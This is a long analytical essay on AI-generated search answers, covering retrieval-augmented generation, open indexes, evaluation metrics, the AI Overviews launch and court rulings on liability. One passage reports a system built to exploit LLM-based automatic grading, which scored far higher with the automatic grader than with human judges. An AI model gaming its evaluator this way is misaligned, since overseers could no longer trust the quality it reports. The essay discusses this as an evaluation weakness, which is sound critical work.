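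Sadeddine and colleagues see teaching people about the weaknesses of language models as the best long-term protection, since users tend to click warnings away. They compare it to teaching people about web scams, which has to go on constantly and doesn't always work. Teaching people to recognize synthetic text looks even harder, because good machine-written text contains few clues and even specialized detectors miss much of it. The EU's AI Act instead requires companies to add machine-readable marks to their models' output. Browsers could then label that output for readers, although people who want to deceive can avoid the marks.

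### Combining ranking and generation

Shah and Bender asked how to combine systems that rank existing pages with systems that write text. Industry answered this question before most researchers got to it, and retrieval-augmented generation is now the usual method. But the combination does not guarantee better answers, since web search clearly improved the accuracy of only one model in three in Ceron's tests.

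The details are still open. Allan and colleagues want models to learn when to search and when to rely on memory, which requires them to estimate their own uncertainty well. The separate check on retrieved text that Joren's group built is a step in this direction. Allan and colleagues also propose pairing a small language model with a large search engine. The model would write and follow instructions, and the search index would supply most of the facts. The facts would be easier to update and the answers cheaper to produce, and there might be fewer hallucinations, but the small model would still have to read the pages correctly.

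Developers also need a new source of feedback to replace the clicks they are losing. A user who types "show me something different" is giving feedback, but it is hard to tell which of ten retrieved pages was at fault. Allan and colleagues suggest tracing each part of an answer back to a page, so that the search engine can learn which pages helped. This would also help readers check the answer and help publishers get paid.

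Computer scientists have published many ways to make rankings fairer, but Mitra (2024) points out in *Search and Society* that companies rarely disclose whether they use any of them, and that few fairness studies use records of real searches. Outside researchers seldom have access to such records. Companies that know users' gender or race may know it only for people who sign in. Those people tend to be happier with the product than other users, so an audit of them could make a system look fairer than it is.

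It isn't always clear what would count as fair, either. Some researchers have proposed giving both ends of the political spectrum equal space in the results. Mitra objects that this treats the two sides as equally sound, whatever they claim. A system that corrected for this would have to judge the claims, and many people wouldn't want Google to do that.

### Who should own the index?

Building an index of the web is expensive, so a few companies decide what most people can find. A shared index would let a library, a university or a small company run its own search engine without first copying the web. The best-known attempt is OpenWebSearch.EU, a European project to build an open web index. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja, 2026) traces the project to worries about the control that companies such as Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Yandex have over search.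 A related charter lists ten demands, including transparency, search without tracking, more control for users and publishers, and democratic oversight.

No one yet knows whether a search engine built on an open index could draw many people away from Google. An open index also doesn't settle whether search engines should write answers, since anyone could put a language model on top of it. It would also contain machine-written pages unless someone kept them out. Its main advantage is that more people could try different designs, including ones that earn no money.

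Shah and Bender also asked whether peer-to-peer systems could make search a public good without massive public investment. Social networks such as Mastodon and Bluesky show that services can run without one central owner, though they have their own problems. Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja think search may have to be decentralized too, but that this alone wouldn't make it serve communities with little power. They want those communities to help design, maintain and govern the system, so they leave the design open and offer problems for the communities to discuss. As a result, there is nothing to test yet.

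Emily Bender makes a similar point about companies that claim to democratize information by letting everyone use their products. "Democracy means shared governance, not just broad access," she writes. She draws on work by Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Raina Bloom. They contrast Google's plan to digitize books, which treated access as a technical problem, with how librarians help particular people in a particular community. Libraries already offer search as a public good, but no library system has the staff to handle billions of questions a day.

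### Should the field improve what people already use?

Critics and defenders of AI search disagree about which of these questions deserve the effort. Shah and Bender would start by studying how people look for information, and use a language model only if it helps. They don't want their field to become a place to test AI. Mitra goes further and argues that researchers should decide which systems ought to exist, instead of reducing the harm from whatever companies release. In Mitra's view, some systems should be dismantled, and research on making them fairer can distract from that.

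The case for improving existing products is mostly practical. AI Overviews reach so many people that showing sources better could help far more of them next year than a public search engine with few users. Sadeddine and colleagues think language models are "here to stay" and doubt that developers would have improved them as quickly without a public race. Even if they are right, the race may not have been good for users, but researchers who ignore the products leave their design to the companies.

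"Start from human needs" is also less definite than it sounds. In *Control Search Rankings, Control the World*, Coghlan, Chia and colleagues (2025) compare four roles a good search engine might play: customer servant, librarian, journalist or teacher. A customer servant returns what the query literally asks for. A librarian tries to find out what the person really wants, as in Bender's story about the nurse line. All four roles serve human needs, and Coghlan and colleagues don't choose between them. Many users would choose the customer servant, while the case for friction seems closer to the teacher's role.

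Public ownership has its own risks. Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja object that the European project serves European interests and leaves out most of the world. They also mention a 2025 order by President Trump barring federal agencies from buying AI models that incorporate certain ideas about race and gender, and a Chinese rule against answers that violate "core socialist values". A government that controlled the index could apply similar pressure to every search. Shared governance is meant to prevent such control, so the lack of working examples in search is a serious gap.

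The two agendas compete for money and attention, but they can also help each other. Agarwal and Sen had to alter Google's pages with a browser extension to find out how AI Overviews affect people, and they could study only what was visible from outside. A public search engine with even a modest number of willing users would let researchers change the ranking, the sources and the friction directly, and publish the results.

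## How could such a system be tested before release?

Search companies can already run such experiments on their own products, and could do so before release. But first they would have to decide what counts as good enough. In *Envisioning Information Access Systems*, Shah and Bender set four conditions that a language model's use must meet to be beneficial and safe.

### The four conditions

| Condition | What a tester could examine | Difficulty |
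|---|---|---|
| Only the form of the language matters, not the content | The kind of question people ask | Excludes almost every search |
| Fluent text misleads nobody | How often people believe false answers | No system would have a perfect record |
| Someone can identify and filter out bias and hate | How much gets past the filter | People disagree about what counts as bias |
| The developer did not steal data, exploit workers or waste energy and water | The developer's records | The answers themselves reveal nothing about it |

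The condition about form rules out too much if taken literally, because people search to find content. It even rules out one of the critics' own examples, the half-remembered film title, since a title is either right or wrong. Shah and Bender's other example, computer code, fits better, because they see it as a kind of translation from a description into a programming language. But code that runs may still contain a security hole. An easy check also doesn't help if people skip it, and Shah and Bender mention that Stack Overflow's users often passed on machine-written answers without testing them.

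A more workable condition would limit the errors that people fail to catch. If a share e of answers is wrong and users catch a share c of the errors, then 1,000 answers leave

1,000 × e × (1 − c)

uncaught errors. Suppose a system gets 10% of film titles wrong and users catch 95% of the mistakes. That leaves 5. If it gets only 1% of drug doses wrong but users catch 20% of those mistakes, that leaves 8, and each of them could injure someone. The acceptable number should therefore depend on the harm an error can do.

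The condition about how developers build models is reasonable, but it needs a separate audit, and a model that fails it does so for every use. None of the conditions includes a comparison with what people would use instead. Ordinary search engines also mislead people and return hateful pages, so the conditions, read strictly, would rule them out too. The conditions are more useful as a list of things to investigate than as requirements that a system must meet.

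### Why scores for ranked links don't fit

Researchers usually test search engines with a fixed collection of documents, a set of queries, and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each query. A common score gives each result a relevance grade and divides it by a number that grows as the result gets further down the list:

DCG = Σᵢ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

Suppose the first three results have grades of 3, 0 and 2. They score 3/1 + 0 + 2/2 = 4. The best order (3, 2, 0) scores about 4.26, so this engine gets 4/4.26, or 94% of the maximum.

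A written answer has no list positions to score. Researchers can still grade the pages the system retrieved, but a model can write a false sentence even from highly relevant pages. Judgments of written answers are also much harder to reuse. A page's grade for a query applies to every engine that returns that page, but a model may write a different answer each time. LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court examining Google's AI answers in a trademark case, noted that the system generates a new answer for each query and that the answers can't be reliably repeated. Jetstream Security, summarizing the New York Times investigation of AI Overviews, reports conflicting answers within seconds.

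Testers have to ask each question more than once. If a system answers a question wrongly one time in ten, testers who ask it once will miss the problem 90% of the time. With five independent tries, they will still miss it 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and it takes 29 tries to bring that below 5%.

### Scoring an answer in pieces

Alternatively, testers can split an answer into short facts and check each one. Sewon Min and colleagues did this in 2023 with a method called FActScore, which compares machine-written biographies with Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58% at the time. With any such score, an answer containing only one correct fact gets 100%, so testers also have to measure what answers leave out.

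The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs, started a track for testing retrieval-augmented generation in 2024. Teams submit answers to the same questions. For each question, assessors list the "nuggets", or facts that a good answer should contain, and mark which are vital. They then record whether each answer covers each nugget fully, partly or not at all. They separately grade whether the cited passages support each sentence. In 2025 the organizers switched to questions several sentences long, which are closer to what people now ask chatbots.

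Suppose a system answers "What should I do if someone has a seizure?" in four sentences, and the first, second and fourth each have a link. The first two sentences contain two facts each.

| Sentence | Fact in the answer | True? | Does the cited page support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turn the person on their side | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | Put something soft under their head | Yes | No, it isn't mentioned |
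| 2 | Time the seizure | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Call an ambulance if it lasts over ten minutes | No, the limit is five | No, the page gives five |
| 3 | Don't hold the person down | Yes | No page cited |
| 4 | Most seizures end within a few minutes | Yes | Yes |

Five of the six facts are true (83%), but only three have support (50%). Grading by sentence gives 1 point for a fully supported sentence and half a point for a partly supported one. The answer earns 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 1 = 2 points, which is 50% across all four sentences, or 67% across the three that have a link. If the five vital nuggets are to turn the person on their side, time the seizure, call for help after five minutes, avoid holding the person down and put nothing in their mouth, the answer covers three of them, so its completeness is 60%.

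A company could truthfully advertise the 83%. But none of these scores penalizes the ten-minute mistake more than a missing link for the cushion, even though the mistake could delay an ambulance by five minutes. HealthBench deducts points for dangerous statements. If each vital nugget earns 5 points and the wrong time limit loses 10, the answer gets (15 − 10)/25, or 20%. Somebody, preferably a physician, has to choose those weights, and a company shouldn't choose them after seeing its results.

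### Questions chosen to cause trouble

A sample of typical queries will contain few of the questions that cause the worst answers, so testers need to add some. They could start with questions that contain false premises, which are common. Xinyan Yu and colleagues found false premises in about a quarter of the questions they examined from an online forum. FreshQA, a set of 600 questions that Tu Vu and colleagues published in 2023, includes such questions alongside others whose answers change over time. An answer to a false-premise question passes only if it disputes the premise. Testers should also include ordinary questions, because otherwise a system could pass by disputing every premise.

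Small changes in the wording of a question can also change the answer. *Envisioning Information Access Systems* reports that in January 2021 Google gave different snippets when asked when "people" came to America and when "humans" did. The snippet for "people" implied that the word meant white Europeans. Testers can look for this problem by asking each question in several wordings and comparing the answers.

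Google's autocomplete is another source of test questions. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that one of the overviews that falsely linked German publishers to scams appeared when users typed a publisher's name and accepted the suggestion to add the word for "scam". Google could have collected such suggestions in advance and tested the answers. This would be an obvious step, because Google itself suggests these questions to users.

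To test questions with no good answer, testers can remove the pages that contain the answer and check whether the system responds that it found nothing. They can also plant a false page and check whether the system repeats it. Jetstream Security reports that a single blog post could get Google to present false information. The scoring needs to penalize wrong answers, as Kalai's group proposed.

### Trials against ordinary search

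Grading answers doesn't show what people will do with them. To find out, a company would randomly give some people the new system and others a list of links, set both groups the same tasks, and compare how many decisions each group gets right. The tasks should include some where the system is wrong and some where a prominent web page is wrong, which the SUV experiments did not include.

Such trials need to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two success rates that average p, each group needs roughly

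n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

people, if each does one task. Detecting a rise from 90% to 93% takes about 1,400 people per group. That is a lot for a university but very few for Google. A trial for a medical product would need more, because serious mistakes are rarer and the company would want to look at older people and poor readers separately.

Allan and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, in which "digital twins" of users try out the system. Testers could run many variations of the same twin to see how widely people's reactions might differ. Allan and colleagues also want tests that follow a whole conversation instead of grading one reply. Shah and Bender, however, include using language models in place of people in surveys among the harmful uses. Simulated users could help find dialogues that go in circles. They are much less useful for finding out whether a tired parent would notice a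 wrong dose, because testers would first have to know how often real parents notice.

### Can a language model do the grading?

Testing at this scale takes so many judgments that companies and researchers increasingly use language models to make them. Allan and colleagues call for research on the limits of this practice, and results from TREC's 2024 track show why people disagree about it.

Shivani Upadhyay and colleagues compared human judgments of relevance with those of a language model for 77 entries from 19 teams. Both sets of judgments ranked the entries in much the same order, and the group concluded that the model could replace people for this purpose. Agreement on single judgments was lower. Nandan Thakur and colleagues had GPT-4o and human assessors grade whether cited passages supported the answers. With three grades to choose from, the model and the humans chose the same one 56%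 of the time. If each grade were equally common, chance alone would produce 33% agreement, so the result is about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The match rose to 72% when the assessors started from GPT-4o's grade and corrected it. Part of that rise may be anchoring, since people who see a suggested grade are more likely to keep it. But the human grades weren't a perfect standard either. When another person independently graded cases where GPT-4o and the original assessor had disagreed, that person agreed with GPT-4o more often.

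A grader can rank systems well and still give the wrong error rate. If it is too lenient to every system by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. A company deciding whether to release a single product needs an accurate error rate, and the grader's estimate can be far from the true rate, as HallOumi's was for health statements. Testers can correct the estimate by having people regrade a random sample, as Agnoli's group did.

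Circularity is harder to fix. Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz object that a developer can build the grader, or something like it, into the product. They entered a system in the TREC track designed to exploit the automatic judgments, and it scored far better with the automatic grader than with human judges. Ian Soboroff, who works on TREC, argues that using a model as the standard of truth also limits the performance a test can measure, because the grader marks a better system's correct answer wrong when the grader lacks the information to recognize it.

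The main danger in a safety test is that the grader makes the same mistakes as the product. A model that wrongly gives the limit for seizures as ten minutes would write the invented answer above and then approve it. Suppose 10 answers in 100 are wrong and a grader catches 90% of wrong answers, so it finds 9. If the grader makes the same mistake as the product on 5 of the 10, and catches 90% of the other 5, it finds only 4 or 5. The measured error rate falls by about half, although the product has not improved.

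The objection is weaker when the grader only has to compare a sentence with a page it has been given. So it seems reasonable to let models judge whether a page supports a sentence, with regular human checks, and to use people or trusted reference answers to check whether the sentence is true in subjects where mistakes are dangerous. The company should also keep some test questions and at least one grader away from the team that builds the product.

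### What a test can show about the web

No test before release can show whether Wikipedia will lose editors or how much synthetic text will end up in search results. These changes take years and depend on what millions of people and rival companies do. A laboratory trial can measure how many links people open, and the company can multiply that by its expected traffic to estimate how many visits websites will lose, but it can't predict which websites will close.

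Staged release could provide better evidence. A company might give the feature to a random 1% of users, then 10%, and stop if serious errors or lost clicks passed a limit it had published beforehand. It could keep a group of users without the feature for a year or more to measure slow changes in habits. But that group would still search the same web as everyone else, so comparing users can't reveal harm to the web itself. Launching in one language well before another would come closer to measuring that harm. Google's early launch in the United States accidentally gave researchers such a comparison for Wikipedia. A company that planned the order could choose languages whose traffic had previously risen and fallen together.

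Monitoring would have to continue after full release, because the web, the model and people's questions all change. With 1,000 randomly chosen answers graded each day and an error rate near 9%, the daily estimate would have a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points. Over a week the margin would shrink to 0.7 points, small enough to detect a rise to 11%. Outside researchers could do the same if companies gave them samples of real queries with personal details removed.

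### The launch of AI Overviews

Google tested AI Overviews before their American launch on May 14, 2024. It had let volunteers try an earlier version for a year, and said people had used it billions of times. Within days of the launch, users were sharing screenshots of absurd answers. One overview recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese on, which came from an old joke on Reddit. Another recommended eating at least one small rock a day, based on a satirical article from The Onion that a geology software company had copied to its website.

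Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, replied on May 30 that the tests had included attempts to provoke bad answers, samples of typical queries and trials on a share of real searches, but that nothing compared with millions of people using the feature. She pointed out that some of the screenshots were fake and that hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. She also said that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, but gave no figure for either.

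This is a fair explanation of why a sample of typical queries didn't include the rocks question, but a less convincing one of why testing missed the general weakness. Reddit jokes and satire were well known, and Google's snippets had already embarrassed the company by repeating bad pages as fact. Testers could have checked for this weakness without predicting the rocks question, by using a few hundred questions for which the best match was a joke.

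Google made more than a dozen changes, which included improving the detection of nonsensical queries, limiting the use of satire and ordinary users' posts where these could give misleading advice, and adding restrictions for health questions. Most of these changes affect when an overview appears and which sources it may use, and Google could have made them before the launch.

Reid also reported that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview had produced a violation of Google's content policies. Those policies cover material such as hateful or dangerous content, so the figure isn't an error rate. Very rare failures are hard to find in advance. If none turns up in n random tries, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, the upper end of a 95% range. To show that dangerous answers occur less than once in 100,000, testers would need 300,000 answers, none of them dangerous.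 At the roughly 6 billion overviews a day estimated earlier for 2026, even a rate of one in 100,000 would mean about 60,000 dangerous answers daily.

### What the law requires in advance

European law comes closest to requiring a test. Under the Digital Services Act, companies that run very large search engines, including Google and Bing, must assess the risks their services pose to public health, elections, fundamental rights and other matters. They must do this every year and before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Outside auditors then review their compliance. But the law sets no maximum error rate, and the companies do the assessments themselves.

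The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and try to make them fail. These duties mainly address large-scale dangers, not wrong answers about seizures. Munich Regional Court I (2026) found in a judgment of May 28 that the parts of the act already in force let people harmed by an answer do no more than complain to a regulator. American federal law doesn't require search companies to test their answers for accuracy.

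### Who answers for errors in Germany

The Munich judgment concerned the case of the publisher and the word "scam". German law has long treated search engines as indirect participants in any harm done by the pages they list, so they have to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. The court decided that Google is instead directly responsible for an AI Overview.

According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court gave the most weight to claims that appeared in none of the sources. The overviews linked two related publishers to unconnected firms, and the article they cited first didn't mention either publisher. The judges also pointed to the overviews' own wording and structure, and to a gap in legal protection, since the publishers couldn't sue the cited websites for claims they never made.

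Google relied on earlier rulings that had excused search engines from checking every page because the internet would be unusable without search engines. The court replied that links already make the web usable, so the exemption doesn't extend to summaries added to them. Google could also have compared its text with the sources. The judges compared someone reading an overview to someone who reads only a newspaper's front page. German press law lets such readers take a self-contained statement at face value.

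Google's other defense was that its system had since revised the text. At one point the overview had included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm. But a search on February 10, eight days after the publishers' lawyer wrote to Google, still produced a version much like the false ones. The court held that the risk of repetition remained and ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google said it would appeal, Security Management reports.

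In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) argues that German courts are coming to hold companies liable for what their AI systems write. In 2025, a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a claim that a chatbot had made up. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted such liability in principle but dismissed the claim before it because the AI overview was not false. In May 2026, a court in Hamm reached a similar result to Hamburg's under unfair-competition law. The Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which may settle the matter.

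The Berlin trademark case had the opposite outcome, with a ruling for Google on June 1, 2026. A perfume company objected that Google's AI answers named cheaper imitations of its scents and linked to the sellers. As SKW Schwarz explain, the court found that the answers closely followed the ordinary search results and linked every statement to one of them. It concluded that users would therefore see the text as a presentation of search results, not as Google's own advertising. Courts apply different tests in trademark and reputation cases, so the Berlin and Munich rulings can both stand. Together they suggest that a company is safer in court when its answers stay close to their sources, which gives it a legal reason to test whether the sources support the answers.

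A court order from Aachen on September 24, 2026, extended the Munich reasoning to AI Mode. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes how entering a doctor's name with the German word for suspension from work produced an account of a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment cases. All of it concerned another former professor. The doctor wrote to Google the same day, but Google declined to act, even after a lawyer's letter. The court observed that if Google had put the doctor's objections to its own AI, the AI would have identified the statements as false. In that case the model would be checking its own output with a detailed complaint to work from, which makes it more likely to find the mistake than in a routine check before release.

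The German courts haven't settled whether a company is liable as soon as it shows a false answer or only after someone complains. The publishers and the doctor had all complained, so neither court had to decide, and the Munich judges expressly left open the possibility of a duty that starts with a complaint. This affects testing because a company that is liable from the start has a reason to look for errors before anyone complains, whereas one that is liable only after a complaint can save money by waiting.

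These rulings also protect only the people and firms that the system makes false claims about. They don't cover the wrong advice about seizures, which damages nobody's reputation. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a reader injured by following advice in an Austrian newspaper couldn't claim under product liability law, because the newspaper was not a defective product. It had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A new directive, which applies to products sold after December 9, 2026, covers software, but its preamble says that information is not a product. Courts will have to decide whether a machine-written answer is software or information.

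### Defamation suits in the United States

Section 230, a US law, protects websites from liability for what other people publish on them, but it may not cover text that a company's own model writes. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, though the court didn't rule on the question.

Even without Section 230, a claimant has to prove defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected the radio host Mark Walters's suit against OpenAI. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen warnings that the chatbot could be wrong and soon established that the story was untrue, so the court found that a reasonable reader in that position wouldn't have taken it as fact. It also found that Walters had shown neither fault by OpenAI nor any damages.

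Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger case on harm. It sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that said the state's attorney general was suing it for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but not this one, and Wolf River says customers canceled contracts after reading the claim. Unlike the journalist in the Georgia case, these customers had no particular reason to doubt the claim, and they were the ones deciding whether to buy. The activist Robby Starbuck also sued Google that year, saying its chatbots had falsely accused him of crimes.
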